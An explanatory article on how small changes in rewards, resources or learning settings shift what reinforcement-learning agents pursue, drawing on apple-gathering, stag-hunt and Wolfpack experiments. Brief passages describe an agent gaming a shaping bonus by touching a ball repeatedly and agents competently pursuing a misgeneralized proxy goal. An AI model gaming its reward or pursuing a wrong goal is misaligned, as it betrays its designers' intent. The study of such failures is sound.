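# How small changes in a strategic environment can change what learned agents pursue

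## What an agent's objective is and what it means for it to change

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a computer program, called the agent, learns by trial and error to choose actions that earn a high score. Researchers use it to train programs that play games and control robots, and to refine language models. The agent's environment is everything it acts in, including rules, resources, time limits and other agents. A small change to the environment sometimes accompanies a large change in the agent's behaviour. For example, an agent that had left its neighbours alone may start to attack them once a resource runs slightly short. Such an agent may have changed its goal, but people use that phrase for at least four different events, which have different causes and remedies.

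### How an agent learns from reward

At each step, the agent receives an observation, chooses an action and receives a number called the reward. The reward function is the rule that determines this number. The agent's policy is its rule for choosing actions based on what it observes. A policy may specify a single action for each observation or give each action a probability.

*Understanding Agent Cooperation* (Leibo, Lanctot and colleagues, 2017) describes a simple world of this sort. Two agents collect apples for reward in a shared space. Each can also fire a beam that temporarily removes the other from the game. Firing earns no reward directly, so an agent benefits from it only by having the apples to itself while the other is gone.

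Training has to take such delayed effects into account, so it pushes up the return, a sum over all later steps in which distant rewards count for less:

$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

Here $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$, and the discount factor $\gamma$ is a number between 0 and 1. Murphy's *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives an example with $\gamma = 0.99$, where a reward of 1 counts as 0.86 if it takes 15 steps to reach and 0.84 if it takes 17. With $\gamma = 0$, only the immediate reward counts, so the beam would be worthless to a forager. We can also interpret $1-\gamma$ as the chance that the game ends at the next step, so the agent acts as if it had roughly $1/(1-\gamma)$ steps left. Most environments are partly random, so training aims to maximize the expected return, which is the average return over many runs.

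At the start, the agent has no information about which actions lead to reward. It tries some, and a learning algorithm adjusts the policy based on the rewards. One family of algorithms estimates the return that follows each action in each situation and favours the action with the highest estimate. Another adjusts the policy directly to raise the expected return. Both need exploration, meaning that the agent must sometimes take actions that do not look best, because a forager that never fires, for example, cannot learn what return firing brings.

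### What other learners add

The foragers live in a strategic environment, where each agent's outcome depends on what the others do. Each forager is part of the other's surroundings, since whether an apple is still there in ten steps depends on where the rival goes. Murphy formalizes this by making the probabilities of moving from one situation to another, as a single agent experiences them, depend on the policies of all the other agents. If the others are also learning, these probabilities drift even while the rules of the game stay fixed. The survey *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023) treats this as a critical departure from what single-agent methods assume, because what an agent needs to learn now depends on what the others are learning.

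A policy can therefore be called best only against a given set of opponents, and one that earns the most against them is a best response to them. An equilibrium is a set of policies, one for each agent, in which no agent can gain by changing only its own policy. It need not be a good outcome. In the prisoner's dilemma, as Leibo and colleagues describe it, two suspects decide separately whether to testify against each other. If both stay silent, each serves one year, and if both testify, each serves two. If only one testifies, that one goes free and the other serves three. Each does better by testifying whatever the other does, so both testify in the only equilibrium, although both would prefer mutual silence. A social dilemma is a game in which all agents do better if they all cooperate, but each has a reason, greed or fear, not to.

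Some games have several equilibria. In Chicken, two drivers head towards each other, and each can stay on course or swerve. With Murphy's payoffs, a driver who stays while the other swerves gets 7 and the other gets 2. If both swerve, each gets 6, and if both stay, each gets 0. The game has two equilibria in which one driver stays and the other swerves. In a third, each driver stays with probability one third and gets about 4.67 on average. The payoffs alone do not determine where a pair of learners will end up.

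Researchers often train such agents by self-play, in which the opponent is a copy of the agent or a collection of its earlier versions, and so improves along with it. In games like chess and Go, where one side's gain is the other's loss and nothing is hidden, self-play provably converges to an equilibrium. In other games it can cycle, with each policy replaced by one that beats it. The guarantee doesn't cover the foragers' game, because two peaceful foragers can both do well.

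### Three meanings of "objective"

In the plainest sense, an agent's objective is the reward function its designer wrote. Anyone with access to the code can read it, but it may not capture what the designer had in mind. Murphy mentions a football-playing agent that receives a bonus for touching the ball and may learn to touch it repeatedly instead of trying to win.

In a second sense, an agent's objective is what its behaviour appears to optimise. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) calls this the behavioural objective. More formally, it is what a perfect version of inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward function from observed behaviour, would recover. By this definition everything has a behavioural objective, even a bottle cap, whose objective is to behave like a bottle cap, so the concept is informative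 only when behaviour looks like a coherent effort to bring something about. The paper also distinguishes the behavioural objective from any objective that a system represents internally and uses to search among its options. A trained network may have no such internal objective and still act as if it were pursuing apples.

Sometimes, however, nobody writes the reward function. *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) contrasts artificial agents, whose rewards come from an engineer, with animals, whose motivation researchers ultimately trace to evolution. An algorithm can play evolution's part. Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, start from a type of agent, a distribution of environments and a fitness function $F$ that scores the agent's whole history. Each candidate reward function $r$, combined with an environment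 $E$, produces a history $h(r,E)$ of learning and acting. The optimal reward function is the one whose histories score best on average:

$$r^* = \arg\max_r \; \mathbb{E}\left[F(h(r,E))\right]$$

Fitness and reward are separate functions here and need not be similar. The search favours whichever reward helps this kind of agent, with its particular limits, do well in these environments, so $r^*$ can change when the environments do, even if $F$ stays the same. This approach is still in use. *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut* (2026) tests whether a reward function selected by an evolutionary algorithm still works when there is an exploit that was absent during the search. An engineer can also use inverse reinforcement learning to infer a reward function from demonstrations, then train a new agent on it.

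### Four routes from gathering to attack

Suppose two foragers used to collect apples side by side and now disable each other on sight. Four quite different histories could explain this change.

One possibility is that the agent's behaviour changes while its reward stays the same. Suppose the designer reduces the number of apples and continues training. At some level of scarcity, which one can calculate from the payoffs, shooting early brings in more apples than gathering peacefully. An apple still earns one point and a shot still earns none, so only the best way to get apples has changed.

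The foragers may instead have learned a different goal in training. For example, the designer may have trained them almost entirely in poor orchards, where disabling the rival nearly always led to more apples. "Disable the rival" was then a proxy goal, meaning that it called for the same behaviour as "collect apples" in most training situations, so pursuing either goal earned nearly the same reward. If the designer then moves the foragers to a rich orchard with apples for everyone, they go after each other instead of collecting apples. The rich orchard is a distinguishing situation, one in which the two goals call for different behaviour. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, study this kind of failure, in which an agent trained on a correct reward competently pursues the wrong goal in new situations. They expect agents to learn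 a proxy when it is simpler than the intended goal or comes with more frequent feedback. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, point out that if training contains very few distinguishing situations, a policy that fails in all of them still earns close to the maximum reward.

A forager that gets stuck against a wall in the rich orchard, by contrast, has lost its skill, and its behavior no longer indicates any goal. Langosco and colleagues consider the competent failure potentially more dangerous, because an agent that capably pursues a wrong goal can use its abilities to reach arbitrarily bad states, while an incompetent agent can cause only accidents.

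The reward function itself may also have changed. For example, a breeder of simulated foragers might assign each one its own point values for getting an apple and for disabling a rival, let them learn, and copy those that survive longest. In poor orchards, a reward function that gives points for disabling rivals might well spread. Foragers with this function attack because attacking itself earns points. Extra training in a rich orchard would tend to correct a forager with a proxy goal, since its reward still comes only from apples, but would reinforce the bred forager's attacks. The breeder's selection criterion, survival, stays the same throughout.

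Finally, a trained model can act differently in a new context without any further learning. Hubinger and colleagues observe that once training ends, a system's output depends directly on its fixed parameters and its input, and no longer on the objective it was trained on. Suppose a language model steers the forager according to written instructions, and the forager starts shooting after someone adds a line saying that the game ends in ten moves. The cause must be the new line combined with whatever earlier training left behind. That may include a proxy goal, so this case can overlap with the others.

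The remedy depends on why the agent attacks. If its reward is unchanged and scarcity made attacking worthwhile, restocking the orchard helps. If it learned a proxy goal, its training should include rich orchards. If its reward was bred, the breeding conditions should change. If it is responding to the wording of its instructions, the remedy is to use different instructions or a wider range of tests.

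### What counts as small and what counts as sharp

A change is small in the designer's sense if it covers little of the range in which the designer would ordinarily set a quantity, as when there are nineteen apples instead of twenty or a deadline comes a few steps earlier. Such a change can still be large when measured by the agent's payoffs. Lowering the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.95 is a change of only about four per cent, but it cuts the horizon from about 100 steps to about 20 and the value of an apple fifty steps away from 0.61 of a point to 0.08. A forager that benefits from a shot only much later therefore loses most of the value of shooting.

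The numerical difference between two reward functions can also be misleading. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, note that multiplying every reward by a positive constant can change the numbers by any amount without changing the ranking of policies. Conversely, two reward functions can be almost identical numerically and rank all policies in opposite order. For example, a forager that earns a thousandth of a point per apple should gather apples, but one that loses a thousandth of a point per apple should avoid them. Skalse and Abate therefore remove the differences that don't affect the ranking and put what remains on a common scale before measuring distance. Distances of this type are small exactly when optimising one reward function can do little harm as judged by the other.

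That method compares reward functions within one fixed environment. When the environment changes, a useful measure is regret, which is how much less an agent earns in a situation than the best possible policy would. In the altered orchard, the old policy's regret is the reward the forager loses by carrying on as before. Regret can be low even when the best behaviour has changed. If gathering and shooting earn nearly equal returns, a change worth a hundredth of a point can reverse which is better, and the old policy loses only that hundredth.

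Whether the agent's behaviour then jumps depends on how it turns estimates into actions. Murphy compares two common rules. One picks at random 10 per cent of the time and otherwise takes the action with the higher estimate. The other gives each action a probability proportional to the exponential of its estimate.

| Estimated value of action 1 | Estimated value of action 2 | Chance of action 1, "take the higher" rule | Chance of action 1, graded rule |
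|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 9.00 | 0.05 | 0.00 |
| 4.00 | 6.00 | 0.05 | 0.12 |
| 4.90 | 5.10 | 0.05 | 0.45 |
| 5.05 | 4.95 | 0.95 | 0.53 |
| 7.00 | 3.00 | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| 8.00 | 2.00 | 0.95 | 1.00 |

A sharp shift is a change from one kind of behaviour to another over a narrow range of an environmental quantity. Between the third and fourth rows, the first rule shifts sharply while the graded rule barely changes. Across the whole table, however, the graded rule also looks like a switch. Anyone who calls a shift sharp therefore has to give the range, the unit and how finely the values in between were sampled. An experimenter who tests only one rich orchard and one poor one cannot tell whether behaviour changes abruptly or gradually between them.

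### Why conduct does not show which shift occurred

All four histories would lead a forager to disable its rival in a poor orchard, so observing this behavior doesn't distinguish between them. This is partly because different reward functions can share the same best policy, as points for apples and points for disabling rivals may do where food is short. An observer who knows how the agent turns rewards into actions can infer more. Skalse and Abate prove that if the agent follows the graded rule, applied to long-run returns, an observer can use its policy to recover the true ranking of all policies for that environment and discount factor.

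Without such knowledge, the ambiguity is far worse. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe an agent as a reward function and a planner that turns it into a policy. They show that any reward function fits any policy, given a suitable planner. The attacking forager may gain reward from apples and be good at getting them, or it may lose a point for every apple and always choose the worst action under its own reward function. More observation can't distinguish these two agents, because they follow the same policy everywhere. Nor can a preference for simple explanations, since reversing the signs of both planner and reward adds almost nothing to the length of the description. Ruling out the second reading requires something beyond the observed behaviour, such as an assumption about how competent the agent is.

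People who build agents can examine more than behaviour. They can read the reward function if they wrote it, look up which situations training contained, and rerun the training with one thing altered. They can also intervene on outcomes. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) proposes a test for intention in which an outcome is guaranteed in advance. If the agent then adapts its behaviour, that outcome was one of the things it intended. For example, the builders could guarantee the forager its apples whatever it does and let it adapt. If it stops shooting, it had been shooting to get the apples. If it continues, a proxy goal or a reward for the attack itself becomes the more likely explanation, and the builders can check the reward function to distinguish between those two.

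## Why the best behaviour can flip when payoffs change slightly

Scarcity can make attacking worthwhile for a forager even if its reward function stays the same. When gathering and attacking earn nearly the same reward, a very small change in the orchard is enough to make attacking the better choice.

### Two foragers and a shrinking supply

Suppose that an orchard yields $a$ apples per step, and that each of two foragers can gather at most one apple per step. If both are peaceful, they share the supply equally, so each gets $a/2$ per step as long as $a$ is no more than 2. One of them can also disable its rival. This costs it five steps of gathering and removes the rival for the next 25 steps. Over those 30 steps, its two plans earn

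$$\text{peace} = 30 \times \frac{a}{2} = 15a, \qquad \text{attack} = 25 \times 1 = 25.$$

The attack earns 25 apples whenever the supply is at least one apple per step, since a lone forager can't gather any faster than that. The two plans tie when $15a = 25$, at a supply of about 1.67. At a supply of 1.7, peace earns 25.5 apples, half an apple more than the attack. At 1.6, peace earns 24, one apple less than the attack. The best behaviour flips between these two supplies, but the best attainable total falls only from 25.5 to 25.

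The rival's total falls much more, from 25.5 apples in the peaceful orchard to five in the other. It gathers all five while the attacker is disabling it. A designer who watched only the first forager's score would see a two per cent drop.

This simplified calculation assumes that the rival never fires back, that late apples count as much as early ones, and that the forager chooses only once between two fixed plans. In Gathering, the apple game of Leibo and colleagues, both players can fire, so the return from attacking also depends on the other player's policy.

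### Smooth values and abrupt choices

Xu (2025), in *The Policy Cliff*, studies in general how the best policy depends on the reward function. The argument starts from the value of an action, which is the return an agent gets if it takes that action now and acts as well as possible afterwards. Suppose a designer alters the reward function, changing no single reward by more than $d$. Let $D$ be the largest resulting change in the value of any action. The immediate reward moves by at most $d$, and everything that follows moves by at most $D$ but counts only $\gamma$ times as much, where $\gamma$ is the discount factor. Therefore

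$$D \le d + \gamma D, \qquad \text{so} \qquad D \le \frac{d}{1-\gamma}.$$

If no reward changes by more than $d$, a standard result is that the value of any action changes by at most $100d$ when the discount factor is 0.99. A reward change of 0.001 can therefore move these values by at most 0.1. With a discount factor of 0.95, the limit is $20d$. So the value of the best behaviour never jumps when the reward changes slightly.

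An agent that takes the action with the highest value can change its choice abruptly, because a small change can reverse the order of two close values. Xu proves that when two actions tie, an arbitrarily small change in reward can make one of them the only best action. The proof raises the value of one tied action by a small amount $\varepsilon$, leaves the other tied actions alone, and derives a reward function that produces these values. That function differs from the original by at most $\varepsilon(1+\gamma)$, which is less than $2\varepsilon$, yet an agent that used to take the other action must switch completely. Choosing at random between tied actions doesn't avoid the jump. If the agent takes each of two tied actions half the time, the smallest advantage for one raises its probability from one half to one.

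The best policy is stable away from ties. Xu shows that it varies continuously if every situation has a single best action and still has one under all nearby reward functions. For an agent with a short list of actions, a small enough change therefore has no effect on the best policy, because there is no action halfway between gathering and firing. *A Geometric Theory of Decision Boundaries in Structured Markov Decision Processes* (Pokou, 2026) shows that an action stays best if its lead over the runner-up is more than twice the largest shift in action values, because at worst the best action loses that much and the runner-up gains it. Combined with Xu's bound, this means that with a discount factor of 0.99, a reward change of size $d$ can't alter the best action in any situation where it leads by more than $200d$.

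How much these flips matter depends on how often an agent's best options are nearly tied. Ingebrand, Zhang and Topcu (2024), in *Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning via Function Encoders*, describe the flips as sparse. In their experience, most small changes to a task change the best policy only slightly or not at all. They note that one can contrive tasks where this doesn't hold, but they don't observe such tasks in practice.

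Xu expects ties to be far more common when developers train language models. If the reward depends only on whether the final answer is correct, a huge number of different texts get the same reward, and any small extra reward decides among them. Developers can use this deliberately. In an experiment Xu discusses, Aggarwal and Welleck gave a model one point for a correct answer and subtracted 0.0003 points for each token (a word or part of a word) by which its reasoning missed a requested length. The model learned to reason at the requested length without becoming less accurate. But a model that missed the target by 1,000 tokens lost 0.3 points, nearly a third of the reward for a correct answer. The experiment therefore shows that a secondary reward can steer behaviour, but it is weaker evidence that a tiny one can.

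### A faster treadmill

Xu's bound covers changes of reward in a world that otherwise stays fixed. A change in how the world works can have a larger effect. Ingebrand and colleagues describe an agent that can go up to a room with a reward of 10 or down to a room with a reward of 1. A treadmill on the way to the upper room pushes the agent back. The agent should go up if it is faster than the belt, but otherwise it can't get through and should go down. When the agent is only slightly faster, a small increase in the belt's speed changes the best route from up to down, even though both rewards stay the same.

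The best attainable reward also drops here, from 10 to 1, whereas the forager lost only half an apple. A bound in *SkillShift-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for agents that use websites, helps explain the difference. Over one step of lookahead, the value of acting well changes by at most the change in reward, plus the change in the probabilities of what happens next times the size of the values at stake. The belt's speed changes only slightly, but the chance of getting across falls from one to zero, with ten points at stake.

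The treadmill example ignores how long the crossing takes. If the agent discounts later rewards, its return declines gradually instead of dropping suddenly. As the belt's speed approaches the agent's, the crossing takes longer and the upper room is worth less. With a discount factor of 0.99, a reward of 10 that arrives 230 steps later than a reward of 1 is worth slightly less than the smaller reward. The agent should therefore give up on the upper room while it can still reach it. Its route still reverses all at once, but the two routes are almost equally good when that happens.

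### When the best action depends on a partner

The stag hunt is a simple game in which a player's best action depends on the partner's policy. Two hunters choose separately whether to hunt a stag, which takes both of them to catch, or a hare, which either can catch alone. If both hunt the stag, each gets 4. If both hunt hares, each gets 1. If only one hunts the stag, that hunter gets 0 and the other gets 3.

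If the partner hunts the stag with probability $p$, hunting the stag earns $4p$ on average, and hunting a hare earns $3p + (1-p) = 1 + 2p$. The stag is the better choice if $p$ is above 0.5. If the payoff for catching a hare while the partner hunts the stag rises from 3 to 3.5, hunting a hare earns $1 + 2.5p$, and the stag is better only if $p$ is above 0.67. A hunter who thinks the partner will hunt the stag with probability 0.6 should therefore hunt the stag in the original game and a hare in the new one.

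Both games have an equilibrium in which both hunters go for the stag and another in which both go for hares. The change of payoff doesn't affect either equilibrium or what each hunter earns in it, since nobody gets the 3.5 in either. In a third equilibrium, each hunter goes for the stag with exactly the threshold probability. *Prosocial learning agents solve generalized Stag Hunts better than selfish ones* (2017) sets this one aside as extremely unstable, because learning pushes both hunters away from it towards one of the other two.

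### Which equilibrium learners reach

The equilibrium that a pair of learners reaches depends partly on where they start. Suppose each hunter begins with a random probability of hunting the stag and keeps adjusting it in the direction that raises its own expected payoff. If both start above the threshold, hunting the stag has the higher expected payoff for each, so both probabilities rise to one. If both start below it, both probabilities fall to zero. The starting points that lead to an equilibrium make up its basin of attraction.

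If the two hunters adjust in small steps at the same rate, they end up hunting stag together when their starting probabilities of hunting stag add up to more than twice the threshold. Half of all starting points meet this condition when the lone hare hunter gets 3, but only about 22 per cent do when that payoff is 3.5. The increase therefore cuts the chance of cooperation by more than half, even though neither hunter receives this payoff in either equilibrium.

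Tang, Yu and colleagues (2021), in *Discovering Diverse Multi-Agent Strategic Behavior via Reward Randomization*, prove that the chance that hunters trained this way learn to hunt the stag is at most one minus the square of the threshold. This is because two hunters who both start below the threshold never learn to do so. In experiments with proximal policy optimization, a widely used training method, they kept the payoffs of 4, 3 and 1 but set the penalty for hunting the stag alone at between 5 and 100 points, which puts the threshold between 0.86 and 0.99. In ten runs per setting, the agents rarely learned to hunt the stag, and they did so less often as the penalty grew.

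Shcherbinin, Redina and colleagues (2026), in *Equilibrium Selection in Multi-Agent Policy Gradients via Opponent-Aware Basin Entry*, mapped the basins of a stag hunt by starting pairs of learners from a grid of 441 combinations of policies. With ordinary training, 27 per cent of the pairs ended up cooperating. The share rose to 42.6 per cent with a method that accounts for how each agent's policy affects its partner's future learning, and all the gains were close to the boundary between the basins. The results for neural networks are much less clear. In the cooperative cooking game Overcooked, every method had a median return of zero, and the best average was due to a single run that reached 117.

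The learning rule can also decide the outcome, even when the payoffs stay fixed. *Equilibrium Selection for Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) compares learning rules in a two-stage stag hunt. Under one rule, agents usually play their best response but sometimes err. Theory predicts that these agents settle on hunting hares as the error rate approaches zero, and 100 simulated runs matched this prediction. Under another rule, which other researchers designed to find the best outcome for everyone, agents should settle on hunting the stag in the same game.

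In *Strategically Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2026), the agents' aversion to risk determined what they learned to hunt. Pairs with low aversion hunted the stag and earned a joint return of about 60, while highly averse pairs hunted hares and earned about 20. But when a partner behaved erratically, the highly averse pairs' returns held up, while the stag hunters' returns fell sharply.

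*Soft Decentralized Expected SARSA* (2026) proves that, in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, the share of starting points leading to a cooperative equilibrium lies between one sixteenth and three quarters. The exact share depends on how fast the agents learn and how often they keep their old policy instead of updating it. If agents behave differently after a small change to a game, the cause may therefore be a new best response or a change in which starting points lead to each equilibrium. Rerunning the training from many starting points helps to tell these causes apart.

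### Smoothing the jump with randomness

Designers need not train agents to pick the best action every time. Entropy regularization adds a bonus to the reward at each step for acting unpredictably. The bonus is the entropy of the agent's choice multiplied by a number $\alpha$, called the temperature. Entropy is zero if the agent always takes the same action and highest if all actions are equally likely. The policy that maximizes reward plus bonus is the softmax, which is the graded rule in Murphy's comparison with every value first divided by $\alpha$. *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that the ordinary rule of taking the best action returns as the temperature approaches zero.

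Xu proves that this removes the jump. If no reward changes by more than $d$, the probability of any action changes by at most

$$\frac{d}{2\alpha(1-\gamma)}.$$

With a discount factor of 0.99 and a temperature of 1, a reward change of 0.001 shifts probabilities by at most five percentage points. At a temperature of 0.1, the limit is 50 percentage points, which permits something very like a jump. The foragers show the same pattern if the first one chooses between its two plans by this rule:

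| Apples per step | Attack's lead over peace | Chance of attack, temperature 0.1 | Chance of attack, temperature 1 | Chance of attack, temperature 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 2.5 | 1.000 | 0.924 | 0.622 |
| 1.6 | 1.0 | 1.000 | 0.731 | 0.550 |
| 1.7 | −0.5 | 0.007 | 0.378 | 0.475 |
| 1.8 | −2.0 | 0.000 | 0.119 | 0.401 |
| 2.0 | −5.0 | 0.000 | 0.007 | 0.269 |

When the supply falls from 1.7 to 1.6, the chance of attack rises from 0.38 to 0.73 at a temperature of 1, and from 0.007 to nearly 1 at a temperature of 0.1. The change is gentle only at a temperature of 5, but the forager then attacks 27 per cent of the time even in an orchard with plenty for both, where each attack loses it five apples (last row). Xu similarly writes that the agent gives up some reward, acts less decisively, and keeps taking flawed actions whose values are close to the best. When the worry is a rare and harmful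 action, a policy that changes smoothly because it always takes that action occasionally is not obviously an improvement.

Xu's guarantee also assumes that everything else stays fixed, an assumption that fails when several agents are learning. Leonardos and Piliouras (2020), in *Exploration-Exploitation in Multi-Agent Learning*, analyse agents that all use the graded rule. They show that a tiny change in the temperature can create or remove equilibria, and that a period of extra randomness can leave the agents better or worse off by any factor, depending on the game.

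The stag hunt with the payoff of 3.5 gives an example. The stag's lead over the hare is $1.5p - 1$, so two hunters who follow the graded rule are in equilibrium when

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(1.5p - 1)/\alpha}}.$$

At a temperature of 0.160, there is a solution in which each hunter goes for the stag about 89 per cent of the time. At 0.161 that solution no longer exists, and in the only one left each hunter goes for the stag about twice in a thousand hunts. Each hunter responds smoothly to the other, but whenever one goes for the stag slightly less often, the stag becomes less attractive to the other, and cooperation collapses. Lowering the temperature to 0.160 again doesn't restore cooperation, because the hunters now start from mutual distrust, which is also an equilibrium at 0.160. Leonardos and Piliouras call this path dependence, meaning that the outcome depends on the whole history of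 the temperature as well as its final setting.

### Optimal policies and trained ones

The theorems about jumps describe exactly optimal policies, while real training only approximates such policies. Pokou's margin illustrates how this affects the foragers. If an agent's estimates of its two plans can each be wrong by up to one apple, it may rank them wrongly whenever the true lead is less than two apples, as it is for any supply between about 1.53 and 1.8. Within that band, two training runs in the same orchard can produce one peaceful forager and one attacker. An experimenter who averaged over many runs might see attacks become gradually more common as apples grew scarce, even if each agent either always attacked or never did.

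The training signal is also weak near a tie. At a supply of 1.7, a forager that moves one percentage point of probability from attack to peace gains 0.005 apples on average, and chance variation in the sampled games can easily hide that gain. Xu acknowledges that the analysis leaves out this noise, and suggests that the noise keeps disturbing policies near ties, so that they drift during training and differ from run to run. A policy also depends on which situations the agent happened to meet in training, whereas the theorems assume that the agent acts optimally in every situation.

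Xu tested the prediction on a 72-billion-parameter language model that also handles images. Three reward models scored its answers, one each for safety, human values and general quality. Xu trained two versions on the same data but slightly modified the safety reward model for one. The two versions performed quite differently on a range of safety and values tests unlike their training data. Removing about 200 ambiguous prompts from the training data also made a large difference. This fits the theory, but Xu compares only one model per setting, so some of the difference may be ordinary variation between runs. A second training framework gave comparable results, which counts somewhat against that explanation, but only repeated runs of each setting could measure how much of the difference comes from the altered reward.

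## How resources and rewards lead trained agents to cooperate or fight

The two-forager calculation compares two ready-made plans, but a neural network has to discover its plans by trial and error while its rival is also learning, so it may not learn what the calculation predicts. In *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (2017), Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues at DeepMind trained pairs of networks on the apple game, Gathering, and a hunting game, Wolfpack.

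### Apples and wolves

Gathering takes place on a grid, in episodes of 1,000 steps. At each step, a player can move in four directions, turn left or right, stand still, or fire a beam straight ahead. A player earns one point for each apple it collects, and the apple grows back after a fixed number of steps. A player hit twice by the beam leaves the game for a fixed number of steps, but neither player gains or loses points for the hits.

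Leibo and colleagues varied how long apples take to grow back and how long a player stays out after two hits. A longer absence harms the victim more and gives the attacker more time alone with the apples. Each player was a deep Q-network, a neural network that estimates the return from each action based on the part of the grid it can see. It took the action with the highest estimate, except when it moved at random, and the share of random moves fell from 100 to 10 per cent during training. The two networks learned separately.

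After 40 million training steps, the researchers measured aggressiveness as shots fired relative to the time both players spent in the game. Networks trained with scarce apples and long absences fired more often than those trained with plentiful apples and short absences. These differences emerged early in training and mostly lasted. When the firing rate did change with further training, it nearly always rose.

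In Wolfpack, two wolves chase a prey. When one of them touches it, every wolf within a set distance, the capture radius, receives a reward, which is larger if both wolves are within the radius. Leibo and colleagues varied the radius and the ratio of the team reward to the lone reward, and measured cooperation as the average number of wolves per capture. Increasing either the radius or the ratio raised this average. A wider radius may have raised it partly by counting distant wolves that hadn't changed their behavior. The wolves also learned two ways to cooperate. They could meet first and then hunt together, or one could find the prey and wait for the other.

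In Gathering, the reward function was the same in every orchard, so the extra firing can be explained without any change of goal. In Wolfpack, however, the team bonus and the capture radius are part of the reward function. By varying them, the researchers changed the reward for a capture, and the wolves learned to earn the new rewards.

### Payoff matrices from trained policies

A player in Gathering makes up to 1,000 decisions per episode, compared with one in the prisoner's dilemma, and no single decision in Gathering amounts to cooperating or defecting. Leibo and colleagues therefore apply these words to whole policies. They call a game a sequential social dilemma if it has sets of cooperative and defecting policies whose long-run returns form a social dilemma.

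Four returns decide whether they do. Two cooperators get $R$ each and two defectors get $P$ each. When a defector meets a cooperator, the defector gets $T$ and the cooperator gets $S$. In a social dilemma, $R$ is larger than both $P$ and $S$, and $2R$ is larger than $T+S$, so that steady cooperation beats taking turns at exploiting each other. Greed means that $T > R$ and fear that $P > S$, and at least one of them must hold. Standard versions of three games differ in which of these reasons they contain:

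| Game | $R$ | $S$ | $T$ | $P$ | Greed, $T-R$ | Fear, $P-S$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chicken | 3 | 1 | 4 | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| Stag hunt | 4 | 0 | 3 | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 3 | 0 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

To estimate these returns for Gathering, the researchers took cooperative policies from networks trained with plentiful apples and short absences, and defecting policies from networks trained with scarce apples and long absences. They drew policies at random from the two sets, had them play each other for an episode, and entered the returns in the matching cells of a table. They repeated this until the averages settled, and did the same for every combination of regrowth time and absence length they tested. Each finished table is called an empirical payoff matrix because its values come from play instead of from the rules.

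Some combinations were not social dilemmas, but most of the rest were prisoner's dilemmas. Greed is present because an attacker can take all the apples once a peaceful rival is gone. Fear is present because two attackers tend to take turns removing each other, so each gets some time alone, whereas a peaceful player facing an attacker gets none. In Wolfpack, the same procedure produced all three types of game. A designer who changes the bonus or the radius may therefore change the type of dilemma as well as how tempting it is to defect.

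These matrices depend on how the researchers separated cooperation from defection. Leibo and colleagues note that cooperativeness is usually a matter of degree, so they set thresholds on a measure such as the rate of fire. The matrices leave out policies that fall between the thresholds.

### Patience, experience and network size

The researchers also kept the games fixed and varied the learners. Networks with a higher discount factor defected more readily in both games. In Gathering, this is probably because shooting the rival brings a benefit only later. The effect disappeared when apples grew back faster than one player could collect them, because removing the rival then brought no benefit at any discount factor.

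Each network learned from a store of recent experience, which held either 100,000 or a million steps. Agents with the larger store defected less in both games. Leibo and colleagues suggest that the larger store gives an agent more experience of the other player's policy. This would help an agent dodge the beam more than aim it in Gathering, and would help the wolves coordinate in Wolfpack.

Agents with larger networks fired at their rivals more often in Gathering but hunted together more often in Wolfpack. Leibo and colleagues explain this by saying that larger networks were better able to learn the more complicated policy in each game. In Gathering that policy is attacking, because an attacker has to track its rival and aim, while a peaceful forager can almost ignore it. In Wolfpack it is cooperating, because hunting together takes coordination, while a lone hunter can ignore its partner.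 This explanation fits the results, but the experiment doesn't test it separately, for example by making the beam easier to aim.

If this is right, a small network may be peaceful only because it hasn't learned to fight well. We should then expect a larger network to shoot more in the same orchard with the same reward. The payoff matrix doesn't show this, because it lists what finished policies earn but not how hard they are to learn.

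### A gradual rise in aggression

In the two-forager calculation, the best plan changes at a single level of supply. The trained networks changed more gradually. Leibo and colleagues write in their summary of the experiment that aggressiveness rises as apples become scarcer, and that the larger network is more aggressive at every level of scarcity. They report no level at which peaceful networks suddenly become aggressive.

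One likely reason is that a network makes separate decisions about when to fight, and each can flip at a different level of scarcity. When apples are slightly scarce, firing may be worthwhile only if the rival is close and directly ahead. When they are scarcer, it may also be worthwhile to turn and hunt for the rival. The overall rate of fire can therefore rise smoothly even if every decision flips abruptly. The published curves also show averages, so they are better evidence about the typical rate of fire than about any single network.

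### Press accounts of "aggressive" AI

A network in Gathering can't lose to the other player, because its reward depends only on its own apples and its input includes the nearby grid but no score. Several news outlets nonetheless described the result as a change in the machine's character. Quartz began *Google’s AI got “highly aggressive” when competition got stressful* by asking readers to imagine caring very much about winning, and ScienceAlert wrote that the AI turned highly aggressive when it "feels like it's about to lose". As IFLScience pointed out, the phrase "highly aggressive" probably comes from the paper, where it describes policies that fire the beam often.

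The researchers trained separate networks for each level of scarcity and compared the results. Morris (2017) wrote in *Fortune*, in *Google is Studying How Robots Will Collaborate*, that the agents "quickly turned to sniping" when apples became scarce, which wrongly suggests that peaceful agents became hostile. Morris's other conclusion, that smart robots have no inherent hesitation to harm one another, is closer to the truth for these networks, because an attacker lost only the time it could have spent gathering. A designer could change this by subtracting points for each hit.

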